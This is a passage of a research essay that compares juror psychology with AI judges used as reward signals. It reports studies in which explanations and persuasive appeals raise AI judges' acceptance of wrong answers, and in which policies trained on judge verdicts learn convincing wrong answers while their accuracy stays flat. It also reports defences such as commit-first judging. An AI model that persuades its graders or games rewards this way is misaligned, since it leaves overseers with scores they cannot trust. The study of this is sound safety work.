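Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) tested this idea in an experiment described in Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2022). Participants judged whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe, using 12 pieces of information. Some read the incriminating items first and the exculpatory ones last, while others read a balanced mixture. Halfway through, those who had seen only incriminating items leaned strongly toward guilt. But after reading everything, 32% of them convicted, compared with 40% of those who read the mixture.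 Asking participants halfway through which way they leaned did not entrench their first impression, although the researchers had expected that it would.

This is compatible with the 1988 experiment, where the prosecution always went first and only the order of evidence within each side's case varied. It suggests that making a story easy to follow matters more than telling it first.

### What the story model predicts for AI judges

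Applied to training, the story model predicts that a policy will score higher if it gives the judge a complete and consistent account of why its output is good, even if the account is false. The account could be a chain of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, or a description of checks the policy never ran. The 1992 results suggest that such an account should help the policy less when the judge scores item by item. The evidence for this second prediction is less direct, because Pennington and Hastie's participants judged a single question repeatedly, while an AI judge with a checklist usually answers several different questions.

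Ordinary training may also help a false account succeed, because no opponent gives the judge a competing story that could weaken its confidence in that account. The policy can present its story already in order, whereas jurors have to piece one together from scattered testimony.

### A test on fixed judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested part of the first prediction. They gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no correct answer to compare it with. The questions involved medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Each judge rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main test used 180 answers, 96 of them wrong.

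The researchers kept each answer the same and changed only its explanation. One version was a plain justification written after the answer. Another was the step-by-step reasoning the answering model had produced with its answer. For a third, a model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The two controls were vague text that could accompany any answer and reasoning taken from a different question. The table shows average acceptance rates, calculated from the rejection rates that Cai and colleagues report.

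| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |
| Vague text | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| Reasoning from another question | 25.5% | 46.0% |

A plausible explanation raised the false-positive rate by 12 to 14 points. In this set, 47% of the answers were correct, and a plain justification widened the gap between the share the judges accepted and the share that were correct from about 20 points to about 32. The judges' accuracy fell by less than two points, because they also accepted more correct answers. Someone who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the change.

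The explanations sometimes reversed even firm verdicts. When judges had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time once it came with a plausible one, but only 10% of the time with the vague text.

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept them. If z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

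discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

Plausible explanations lowered the judges' criterion by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, which means that the judges accepted answers more readily. Discriminability, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. The explanations therefore helped wrong answers as well as right ones, as one would expect of advocacy.

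The controls suggest that the content of the explanation mattered. Vague text made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning from another question made them much stricter, even toward correct answers. The story model would predict this for an account that doesn't fit the case. But Cai and colleagues did not vary completeness and consistency separately, or compare a full account with one that had a step missing. Their results support the claim that a plausible account sways a judge, but don't show which of its features matter most.

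More rhetorical explanations weren't more misleading. Three AI models rated how far the explanations relied on things like flattery, threats and appeals to authority. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had zero correlation with the drop in how often wrong answers were rejected. The most rhetorical technique, threats, lowered rejections by 15.2 points in one version of the test, and the least rhetorical, packing in information, lowered them by 14.4. The technique called storytelling lowered them by 11.6 points, slightly less than average. It is a form of emotional appeal, so this result isn't evidence against a theory about causal explanation.

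The range of rhetoric was narrow, however. Average ratings for the techniques stayed below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and every rewrite had to keep the evidence in the original reasoning. Much heavier rhetoric might have a different effect.

Persuasive explanations could also mislead the AI judges about questions they were able to answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. They rejected deliberately wrong answers 84% of the time when the answers had no explanation, but only 77% of the time when they had a persuasive one.

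Explanations did not mislead every judge. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The effect averaged about 20 points for the eight open models and was much smaller for the six commercial ones. Stronger judges may be harder to mislead, although Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations in a separate test on locating objects in pictures.

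These were mostly not reasoning judges, because Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings. In a follow-up, they asked six open models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Without reasoning, plain justifications had raised these models' ratings of wrong answers by 14.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With reasoning, the increase was 11.5 points, but from a higher starting level. Asking a model to reason is also different from training it to judge by reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about judges trained that way.

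In another follow-up, the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single response. This is closer to training, where a policy's output usually reaches the judge as a single text. Explanations then raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points, compared with about 14 when the two were separate.

Cai and colleagues did not test item-by-item scoring. In their closest test, they told five judges to consider correctness, agreement with the image and quality of explanation together before giving one verdict. Plain justifications then lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points instead of 12.8. But the new instructions also made the judges reject fewer wrong answers when there was no explanation, so the rejection rates with explanations were nearly the same, at 35.3% and 33.6%. Simple warnings helped somewhat more. When ten judges saw persuasive explanations,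 telling them to be conservative raised their rejection rate for wrong answers from 24.4% to 30.4%, still well below the 40.2% without explanations.

### From a fixed judge to a policy in training

All of these judges were fixed, and the model that wrote the explanations had never received their scores. Training a model on those scores could make the problem worse. Cai and colleagues found that judges differed considerably in which persuasion techniques affected them most, so a policy trained on a single judge might find a weakness that doesn't show up in an average over 14 judges.

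But training may have less effect than the table suggests. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so the policy should learn to explain itself as long as only some outputs include an explanation. Once all of them do, a judge that is equally lenient toward all gives none an advantage. Further training would then favour misleading explanations only if some worked better than others on that judge.

Zhou's experiment with a model trained on its own verdicts only partly fits the first prediction, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted grew shorter, so it did not accept them for giving longer accounts. A direct test would be to train a policy on questions with known answers, then remove the explanations from its outputs and have the judge score them again. If the policy had learned to persuade through its explanations, the judge should accept far fewer of its wrong answers once the explanations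 were gone. Repeating the training with a judge that scores item by item would test the second prediction.

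## How a stated answer pulls the judge toward it

An AI judge normally reads a finished answer before deciding whether it is right. When people judge in that order, the number or answer they see first, called the anchor, pulls their judgment toward it. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, define anchoring as the assimilation of a numeric judgment to a standard the person has already considered.

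In the best-known experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that seemed to pick a number at random. Participants said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their estimate. When the wheel landed on 65, people estimated 45% on average, and when it landed on 10, they estimated 25%.

The effect is hard to remove. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, it persisted despite a prize for the best estimate, an explicit warning about the direction of the error, and a week's delay. Even the absurd suggestion that Gandhi might have lived to 140 raised estimates of his age. Expertise didn't prevent it either. In one study, trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average considered a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences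 almost 8 months longer for the same crime, although they knew a computer science student had made the demand.

### How an anchor works

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks anything from 25% to 45% is plausible would stop at 45% if they started from 65%, and at 25% if they started from 10%. This can't be the whole explanation, because anchors affect people's estimates even when they already seem plausible and so give people no reason to adjust.

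Mussweiler and colleagues favour selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. When people compare a quantity with an anchor, they test whether the anchor could be right by recalling facts that fit it. Those facts are still fresh when people make their own estimate. In one experiment, participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. Those given the high figure were then faster to recognise words such as "Mercedes", and those given the low figure words such as "VW".

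Selective recall also implies that knowledge may not protect people from anchoring. In one study, participants who had more information about the subject were more strongly anchored, perhaps because they could find more facts to support the suggested number.

Sometimes people take the number as a hint. A house's listing price is some evidence of its value, so it makes sense for an estate agent to give it some weight. That can't explain why a number from a wheel of fortune influences people, but it may matter for AI judges, because a competent model's answer is evidence about the right answer.

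### Requests for damages

Jurors in civil cases often have to decide how much money to award for pain, with little guidance and no upper limit. In 1996, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein gave mock jurors a case based on a real one and varied only how much the injured woman asked for. *Why do people always sue for ludicrous amounts of money?* (2012) reproduces the results from the book *Priceless*.

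| Request | Award |
|---|---|
| $100 | $990 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

The last request was 200 times the one before it but brought only 11% more money. It did not backfire, though the researchers had expected it to. In *What determines how juries decide?*, Bornstein explains that participants thought the women who asked for more were more selfish, and did not think they had suffered more. But these women received more money and were more likely to win their cases.

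A later experiment found a limit to this effect. Marti and Wissler (2000) had mock jurors consider requests of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* reports that the $1.5 million request produced the lowest awards, but the $15 million request produced higher awards than the $25 million one, which jurors saw as overreaching. It isn't clear why $25 million backfired when $1 billion had not in the earlier case.

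Research by the law professor John Campbell suggests that such reversals are the exception. According to JD Supra's *Damages*, he found them in some scenarios, but more often a higher request raised the award while jurors granted a smaller share of the request. In one scenario, jurors awarded 65% of a low request and 56% of a high one. *Time Is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017), which used a video of a trial and 732 participants, also found that large requests led to larger awards.

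In 2016, the same three researchers and a fourth colleague had tested ways for a defendant to respond to a high request. The plaintiff in their malpractice case asked for either $250,000 or $5 million. The defence ignored the figure, attacked it as outrageous, or suggested $50,000 instead. None of these worked well against the $5 million request. The high request made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, but it increased awards by more than enough to offset this. Suggesting a lower figure did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, although many defence lawyers fear that it will. The researchers formed "juries" by combining individual decisions, so the jurors never discussed the case.

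### What jurors said in real deliberations

In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) studied the deliberations of real juries, which researchers rarely have access to. They examined 31 cases, with 33 plaintiffs, in which the jury awarded damages. Jurors criticized the figures that lawyers suggested and often called requests for pain and suffering outrageous. Those requests influenced them less than requests for losses backed by more objective evidence. Diamond and colleagues conclude that extreme requests may not have much undue influence.

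This is better evidence of how jurors talk than a mock trial would be, but weaker evidence of what causes their awards, because nobody assigned the requests at random and a plaintiff with worse injuries will usually ask for more. Jurors can also criticise a number that still affects them. Jury consultants writing in the State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics* describe a mock trial in which a lawyer asked for $175 million for broken bones and a mild brain injury. Although 83% of the mock jurors thought this was too much, all three juries awarded more than $40 million. The consultants had no comparison group with a lower request, so the anecdote shows only that jurors can openly scorn a request and still make a very large award.

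Whether the number means anything to the jurors may matter more. Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, gave 154 people a personal injury case together with either a meaningful number, such as a typical income, or an irrelevant one, the cost of renovating a courtroom. Large meaningful numbers raised awards and small ones lowered them, but awards did not differ significantly between large and small irrelevant numbers. With 154 people spread over several conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of irrelevant numbers, so it doesn't refute the wheel-of-fortune result. But it fits Diamond and colleagues' finding that jurors give more weight to figures with some basis in the evidence.

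An answer in a policy's output is a meaningful anchor in this sense because it addresses the exact question the judge has to settle and usually comes with some working to support it.

### What anchoring predicts for AI judges

If AI judges are open to anchoring, a judge that sees a confident answer will check it less independently than it appears to. It may write that it worked through the problem itself when the answer steered its work. Selective recall applies to AI judges more easily than adjustment does. A judge that starts by asking whether 42 could be right may look for steps that lead to 42. Adjustment, which means moving away from the stated answer but stopping too soon, fits less well when the verdict is either right or wrong, because there is no point between them to stop at.

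The story model also predicts that judges will accept wrong answers, but only when the account that comes with an answer persuades them. Anchoring predicts some leniency even toward an answer given without an account. Anchoring is also a reason to doubt that longer reasoning will solve the problem, because a judge that reasons more could find more support for the answer it was given.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

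Zhou trained models on their own verdicts using questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou counted the correct answers using a hidden answer key, which played no part in the training.

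The model had to give its answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. This kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the 4-billion-parameter version on 1,319 new questions. The judge's acceptance rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was 73.5 points, close to the maximum of about 79 that the starting accuracy allowed. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had nearly mastered school mathematics. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

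To check whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score answers from before and after training. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one.

Anchoring on a stated answer might explain why the judge accepted so many wrong answers before training, but not why it accepted more as training went on, since the policy's outputs stated an answer from the start. The policy must have learned to write wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept. Zhou describes these answers as cleanly structured with faulty arithmetic, but does not isolate the features that made them convincing.

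### Errors that other judges also accept

The policy might have found a quirk that only its own judge had, so Zhou gave the same answers to judges not used in the training, including models from two other families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Zhou also formed a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three did. The shares of correct answers below follow from the error rates Zhou reports.

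| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Correct answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Strict panel of three | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

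Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the mildest of the three training runs. Averaged over all three runs, the panel's false-positive rate rose from about 44% to 65%.

Llama seems to have resisted persuasion best, but it could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones any more, accepting 65% of the correct ones and 57% of the wrong ones. Its lower acceptance of correct answers also suggests that something besides persuasion affected its judgments, since advocacy should help correct answers as well as wrong ones. The panel took on Llama's strictness and did barely better than Llama alone.

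### Why similar judges don't correct each other

Three judges with independent errors would make a strong panel. If each accepted half of all wrong answers, all three would accept only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of them. But suppose that all three respond to how plausible an answer looks. Half the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those. The other half look implausible, and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall, but the panel now accepts

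½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 0.9³, or about 73%.

Zhou proves the general version. Let s be how plausible an answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. If every qᵢ rises or stays level as s rises, and the judges' remaining errors are independent, then

panel's false-positive rate = average over s of [q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ product of the judges' own false-positive rates

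Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this. Under a majority vote, or any other rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer, looking more plausible can only help a wrong answer. The measurements fit the model, though the three judges' errors departed only moderately from independence. The panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if the errors had been independent.

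The proof depends on all the judges using the same signal. A judge that ran a program's tests would have another source of information, so it could catch errors that the other judges miss. Adding judges helps to the extent that they check different things.

Zhou also used the strict panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The false-positive rate of a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. The problem persisted when the policy was trained against a single judge from another model family. A Qwen policy trained on Llama's verdicts ended with a gap of about 40 points.

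### Making the judge answer first

The judge's ordinary instructions already told it to solve the problem independently. Zhou tried stronger instructions to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. After training, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as right only if the two matched. The policy's answer stayed in view throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answers were correct 97% of the time. This test used only 128 questions, and the policy got roughly 90 wrong, so 1.2% is about one answer. In a larger test that supports the result, the judge solved all 1,319 test questions without seeing the policy's answers, and it accepted 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. A Llama judge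 that wrote its own answer first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

A simple bound explains why this works. Suppose a judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the policy's and accepts only an exact match. To accept a wrong answer, it must make the same mistake itself. It can't do that more often than it makes mistakes of any kind, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

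where the accuracy is measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts the judge's accuracy at about 93%, so the rate cannot exceed 7%. The actual rate is lower still because two solvers who are both wrong often give different wrong answers.

Zhou also uses the bound as a test. If a judge is supposed to solve each problem itself and compare answers, but accepts far more wrong answers than its own error rate allows, the policy's answer must be influencing it. The judge with the stronger instructions exceeded the 7% bound by 64.9 percentage points. By a standard result in information theory, the judge's "own" answer carries at least 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information about the answer it was shown. Zhou notes that this holds only insofar as the judge actually solves the problem and then compares answers.

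The remedy also worked during training. When the policy was rewarded for matching an answer the judge had reached without seeing the policy's, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Removing the reward for convincing errors kept the policy from learning to produce them, but its accuracy stayed roughly flat. Even rewarding matches with the known answers had raised accuracy only slightly, so such short training on answers without reasoning may not be able to improve it much.

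### Is this anchoring?

The judges resemble anchored jurors in that a stated answer seems to sway the verdict, instructions to be independent do little, and larger models remain vulnerable. But they differ in the commit-first test, the part of Zhou's study closest to the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw a number before giving their own estimates, and the number distorted those estimates. Zhou's judge also saw a wrong answer first, but this hardly affected the answer it then had to give, which was nearly always right.

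This suggests a more mundane failure, in which the judge doesn't work the problem out unless it is forced to. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens and gave its score before its explanation. In a later experiment, with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems itself could reason and had 2,048 tokens. The two judges therefore differed in how much work they could do as well as in whether they saw the policy's answer.

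The same concern applies to using the bound as a test. The 4-billion-parameter model got only about 30% of the 128 questions right when it answered without reasoning. If the judge with stronger instructions reasoned as little, the bound on its false-positive rate would be about 70%, not 7%, and a rate of 71.9% would be little evidence of anchoring. Zhou's conclusion that anchoring is the cause needs a further control, a judge that has the same room to reason but doesn't have to commit to an answer first.

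The kind of anchoring seen in jurors is also unlikely in school mathematics, because the judge could solve these problems when it tried, while a juror can't calculate the correct damages for a broken leg. Anchoring might reappear on questions where the judge has to estimate. Researchers could test this by showing a judge high or low figures, some of them openly random, and measuring how far its estimates move.

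The practical prediction for training still held. The judge checked answers much less independently than its instructions implied, and it accepted a growing share of the policy's wrong answers. But Zhou's training experiments did not test judges that reason at length before every verdict. Such a judge may solve the problem itself without being told to, or reason backward from the answer it has read.

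### When the effect is smaller

The largest gaps came from models that could not reason before answering. When Zhou let the policy reason normally, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points, since the policy made few errors. But in one of these runs, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

Low accuracy can also arise naturally. On recent programming problems, a small model that reasoned normally was right about 30% of the time and had a gap of 27.5 points before any training. Zhou then had it write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and had the judge choose among them. As the judge's options increased from 1 program to 16, the gap grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Selection applies a pressure similar to that of training, since it also favors programs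 the judge rates highly.

The result also varies between models and between runs. With a Gemma model as policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Outputs grew longer in the three affected runs, whereas Qwen's convincing errors had grown shorter, so the two policies probably learned different ways to persuade the judge. The effect was weaker with Llama as policy and judge. Llama initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce.

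However, a strict judge can still be a poor one. When Llama judged programs under strict instructions, it accepted none of the wrong ones but only 10% of the correct ones. Under more balanced instructions, it accepted 97% of the correct programs but also 92% of the wrong ones.

Committing to an answer first helps only a judge that can solve the problem. In the programming test, it cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. If a judge can solve only 40% of the problems, the bound still allows up to 60% of wrong answers to get through. Developers who use an older model to judge a newer one could have this problem on the hardest questions.

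The policy and the judge may also make the same mistakes. Zhou's guarantee holds only if the judge reaches its answer independently, and two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar text, may share misconceptions. In school mathematics they rarely made the same errors, but when a question has a popular wrong answer, both could easily give it.

Finally, the judge needs a single answer to compare. Two good essays on why cities plant trees may have hardly a sentence in common, so a mismatch with the judge's own essay would not measure quality. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work a judge could instead commit to grading criteria or runnable tests before it reads the output, but has not tried this. Criteria written in advance would keep the output from influencing which standards the judge applies, but the essay could still influence the judge's decision about whether it meets them.

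## How much presentation sways juries and AI judges

Jury research suggests that presentation can change verdicts, mainly in close cases, but less than many trial lawyers assume. If AI judges also respond to presentation, a model they grade could raise its score by describing the same work more impressively.

### Framing, credibility and delivery

Framing is the choice of which facts to stress and what to call them. Credibility is how expert and trustworthy the speaker seems. Delivery is the manner of speaking, including how fluent, organised or forceful it is. A lawyer can alter any of these without changing the evidence.

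*As lawyers in Trump’s hush money case know well* (Cyprus Mail, 2024) describes an example of framing from the opening of Donald Trump's hush money trial. The prosecutor told the jury that Trump had orchestrated a criminal scheme to corrupt the 2016 presidential election. Trump's lawyers said there was nothing wrong with trying to influence an election: "It's called democracy." Both descriptions could fit the same conduct, but a juror who thinks of it as corruption will look for a crime, while one who thinks of it as campaigning may not.

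Framing can mislead even when every stated fact is true. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who reads a model's summary of the evidence on a treatment. The wording could lead the doctor to a worse decision even though the evidence is accurate. In a test where language models played the decision-makers, differences in wording affected their decisions.

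A policy's delivery consists of tone, fluency and layout, since it has no voice or face. It can seem credible by using technical terms or by mentioning checks and experts. Credibility is sometimes good evidence, since a surgeon's view of an operation deserves more weight than a stranger's. But if a policy claims during training that an expert reviewed its answer, it has made that up.

### Opening statements

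*Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (Diamond, Casper and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1981 experiment in which Pyszczynski and Wrightsman varied how much lawyers told mock jurors in their opening statements. When the prosecutor previewed the evidence in detail, jurors generally favoured the prosecution early and continued to do so. When the prosecutor gave only a brief introduction, jurors favoured the defence at first, but continued to do so only if the defence's opening had also been brief. A detailed opening therefore did not help both sides equally.

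In a companion experiment, the defence lawyer promised an alibi witness who never appeared. The promise still made jurors less inclined to convict, but that advantage disappeared when the prosecutor pointed out that the witness had not testified. In ordinary training, a policy has no opponent to point out this kind of exaggeration.

Park, Feigenson and Cheng tested framing more directly by varying how lawyers described a video that participants would later see. The prosecution's wording changed how responsible participants held the defendant, a police officer, but didn't change their verdicts. The defence's wording had no comparable effect. The prosecution's wording couldn't have raised the conviction rate much, however, because 89.5% of participants found the officer guilty of murder even when the wording was neutral.

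Some trial manuals claim that 80–90% of jurors have made up their minds by the end of the opening statements. To check this, Diamond and colleagues showed a recorded death penalty hearing to 126 people called for jury service and asked for their verdict after each stage. After the openings, 30% changed their verdict at least once, and 18% ended with a different verdict from the one they first gave. Support for the death penalty was 39% after the openings, reached 54% after the prosecution's expert testified, and finished at 48%. The jurors who never changed may still have weighed the later evidence, since the prosecutor's opening had summarised it accurately.

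### A lawyer's credibility against the evidence

In Wood's *Decision-making in Civil Litigation* (2014), a study that also appeared as a journal article in 2019, 446 participants watched a mock trial in which a woman sought $500,000 in a case about ovarian cancer and a chemical found in water. The study varied whether each side's lawyer was credible, down to details such as gaudy ties and flashy watches, and whether the plaintiff's evidence was strong or ambiguous.

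In Wood's study, the plaintiff won 81% of the verdicts when her lawyer was credible and 64% when he wasn't. She won 78% with strong evidence and 68% with ambiguous evidence. These results don't show that credibility matters more than evidence, because the study varied credibility much more than it varied the strength of the evidence. Participants' ratings of her lawyer differed by about two standard deviations between the credible and non-credible versions, while their ratings of the evidence differed by only about a quarter of one between the strong and ambiguous versions.

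The effect of having a credible plaintiff's lawyer seemed to depend on both the strength of the evidence and the credibility of the defence lawyer. When the defence lawyer was credible, a credible plaintiff's lawyer raised the share of verdicts for the plaintiff from 52% to 81% if the evidence was ambiguous, but made no clear difference if it was strong. When the defence lawyer was not credible, the credibility of the plaintiff's lawyer made a difference with strong evidence but had no clear effect with ambiguous evidence. Wood had not predicted this pattern, and it only just reached statistical significance.

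Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were also more influenced by the lawyer's credibility. Among them, a credible plaintiff's lawyer won 88% of verdicts and a non-credible one won 59%. Credibility made no difference among participants who dislike effortful thinking. Wood had expected the reverse, and suggests that those who enjoy effortful thinking treated the lawyer's credibility as useful information. An AI judge that reasons at length might do the same with signs of expertise in an output.

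### What happens in real trials

Studies of real trials find weaker effects. For *Attorney Communication and Impression Making in the Courtroom* (Linz, Penrod and McDonald, 1986), trained observers rated the opening statements in 50 Wisconsin trials. They found the prosecutors' openings better organised and more informative than the defence's, but neither quality was related to who won. With only 50 trials, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have been statistically significant, so the study could rule out a strong link but not a modest one.

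Shinall (2010), in *Slipping Away from Justice*, had a larger sample: 320 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The juries convicted in 153, acquitted in 124 and could not agree in 43. In each case, the judge, the opposing lawyer and the jurors rated the lawyers' skill from 1 to 7. Shinall then fitted a probit model, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1:

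probability of conviction = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × prosecutor's skill + b₂ × defence lawyer's skill + controls)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The controls included the type of crime, the race and sex of the defendant and victim, and the number of witnesses, experts and exhibits on each side.

With the jurors' ratings, b₁ was 0.76, which Shinall reports as a rise of about 30 percentage points in the chance of conviction for each extra point of prosecutor skill. That figure is the slope of the curve where the chance of conviction is 50%. A full extra point raises the chance from 50% to about 78%, but from 90% to only about 98%. This difference comes from the shape of the curve chosen for the model, so the larger effect of skill in close cases is an assumption rather than a finding. A full point is also a large difference, since the standard deviation of the jurors' average ratings was 0.7.

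The defence lawyer's skill had no significant effect on verdicts, and neither lawyer's skill affected sentences. Shinall attributes the difference between the two sides to the burden of proof, because a prosecutor who performs badly loses even if the defence does little. But about 80% of the defence lawyers were court-appointed, so few of them may have been exceptionally skilled.

The jurors' ratings may also reflect the strength of the case rather than the prosecutor's skill. A juror who finds the evidence convincing will probably think the prosecutor did well, and counting exhibits does not measure how convincing they are. When Shinall used ratings by judges or opposing lawyers instead, they did not predict verdicts. Jurors may be swayed by qualities that lawyers don't notice, and a whole jury's average rating is less noisy than one judge's. Still, the link between jurors' ratings and verdicts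 is weak evidence that skill changes verdicts.

*The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* has the same weakness. It surveyed 572 federal jurors in Iowa after their service, when the verdict could already have coloured their opinions. Each additional point out of five that jurors gave the prosecutor's or plaintiff's lawyer's closing argument multiplied the odds of a verdict for that side by about five. Ratings of the same lawyers' opening statements didn't predict the verdict, and defence lawyers with better-rated openings lost more often. These odd results could be accidental, because such ratings tend to be correlated and the statistical model included seven of them at once.

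Jurors also say little about lawyers, though people can be influenced by things they never talk about. In the 94 mock deliberations that Diamond and colleagues recorded in the 1990s, jurors mentioned the lawyers about four times per case, and only 6–7% of those comments concerned a lawyer's personal qualities. Experienced antitrust lawyers who performed one of the cases in front of colleagues were dismayed that the jury barely mentioned them.

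### Lawyers who choose their cases

A lawyer's record of wins is a poor guide to skill. Famous defence lawyers can turn down cases they expect to lose, and innocent defendants may spend more on a lawyer. Both make expensive lawyers look better than they are. Prosecutors' offices may give their weakest cases to their best prosecutors, which would make them look worse.

A 2007 study by Abrams and Yoon avoided this problem by using more than 11,000 cases from a Nevada public defenders' office that assigned its lawyers to defendants at random. Clients of more experienced defenders had better results, while the lawyer's law school made no apparent difference. Shinall objects that experience isn't the same as skill and that prosecutors weren't assigned at random. Not all of the cases went to trial, so experienced defenders may have helped some clients by negotiating rather than by persuading juries.

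### Presentation beside evidence

In *The Science of Advocacy*, a guide for trial lawyers, Penrod, Linz and colleagues state that the evidence affects a verdict far more than all other influences combined. They expect their advice to help most when the evidence is balanced or ambiguous. This is an expert judgment, not a measurement, but it would explain why experiments find larger effects of presentation than studies of real trials do. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers keep the evidence constant and often choose a case that could go either way. Few real cases are that close. In a study by Kalven and Zeisel, jurors were evenly split in only 10 of 225 cases. The trial judges in that research also thought the opposing lawyers were evenly matched about three-quarters of the time, so the lawyers' skills may often cancel each other out.

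Evidence is therefore the main influence on verdicts. In a close case, presentation might still shift verdicts by 20 or 30 percentage points, as it did in Wood's experiment, but its average effect on real trials is probably much smaller.

Close cases may be common in training, because a policy's eight answers to one question are often similar in quality. A judge that ranks them may have little besides presentation to distinguish them by.

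### What this predicts for AI judges

If these findings hold for AI judges, presentation should matter most when a judge can't tell from the content whether an output is right. Visible overselling should also backfire, but the evidence for this is thinner. The missing alibi witness stopped helping the defence once the prosecutor mentioned it, but that doesn't show it hurt the defence. A request for $25 million in damages backfired in one experiment, while a request for $1 billion did not in another.

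### Appeals added to wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasive language raises the scores of wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes for up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks. Fourteen AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive appeal added to the otherwise unchanged text.

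The table covers the four judges in the main analysis, with 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each appeal. The last column is calculated from the individual results. The changes are percentages of the original score, not points on the scale.

| Appeal | Combinations where the score rose | Average rise in those | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the judge approved similar work before) | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
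| Reciprocity (the writer took care and hopes for fair treatment) | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
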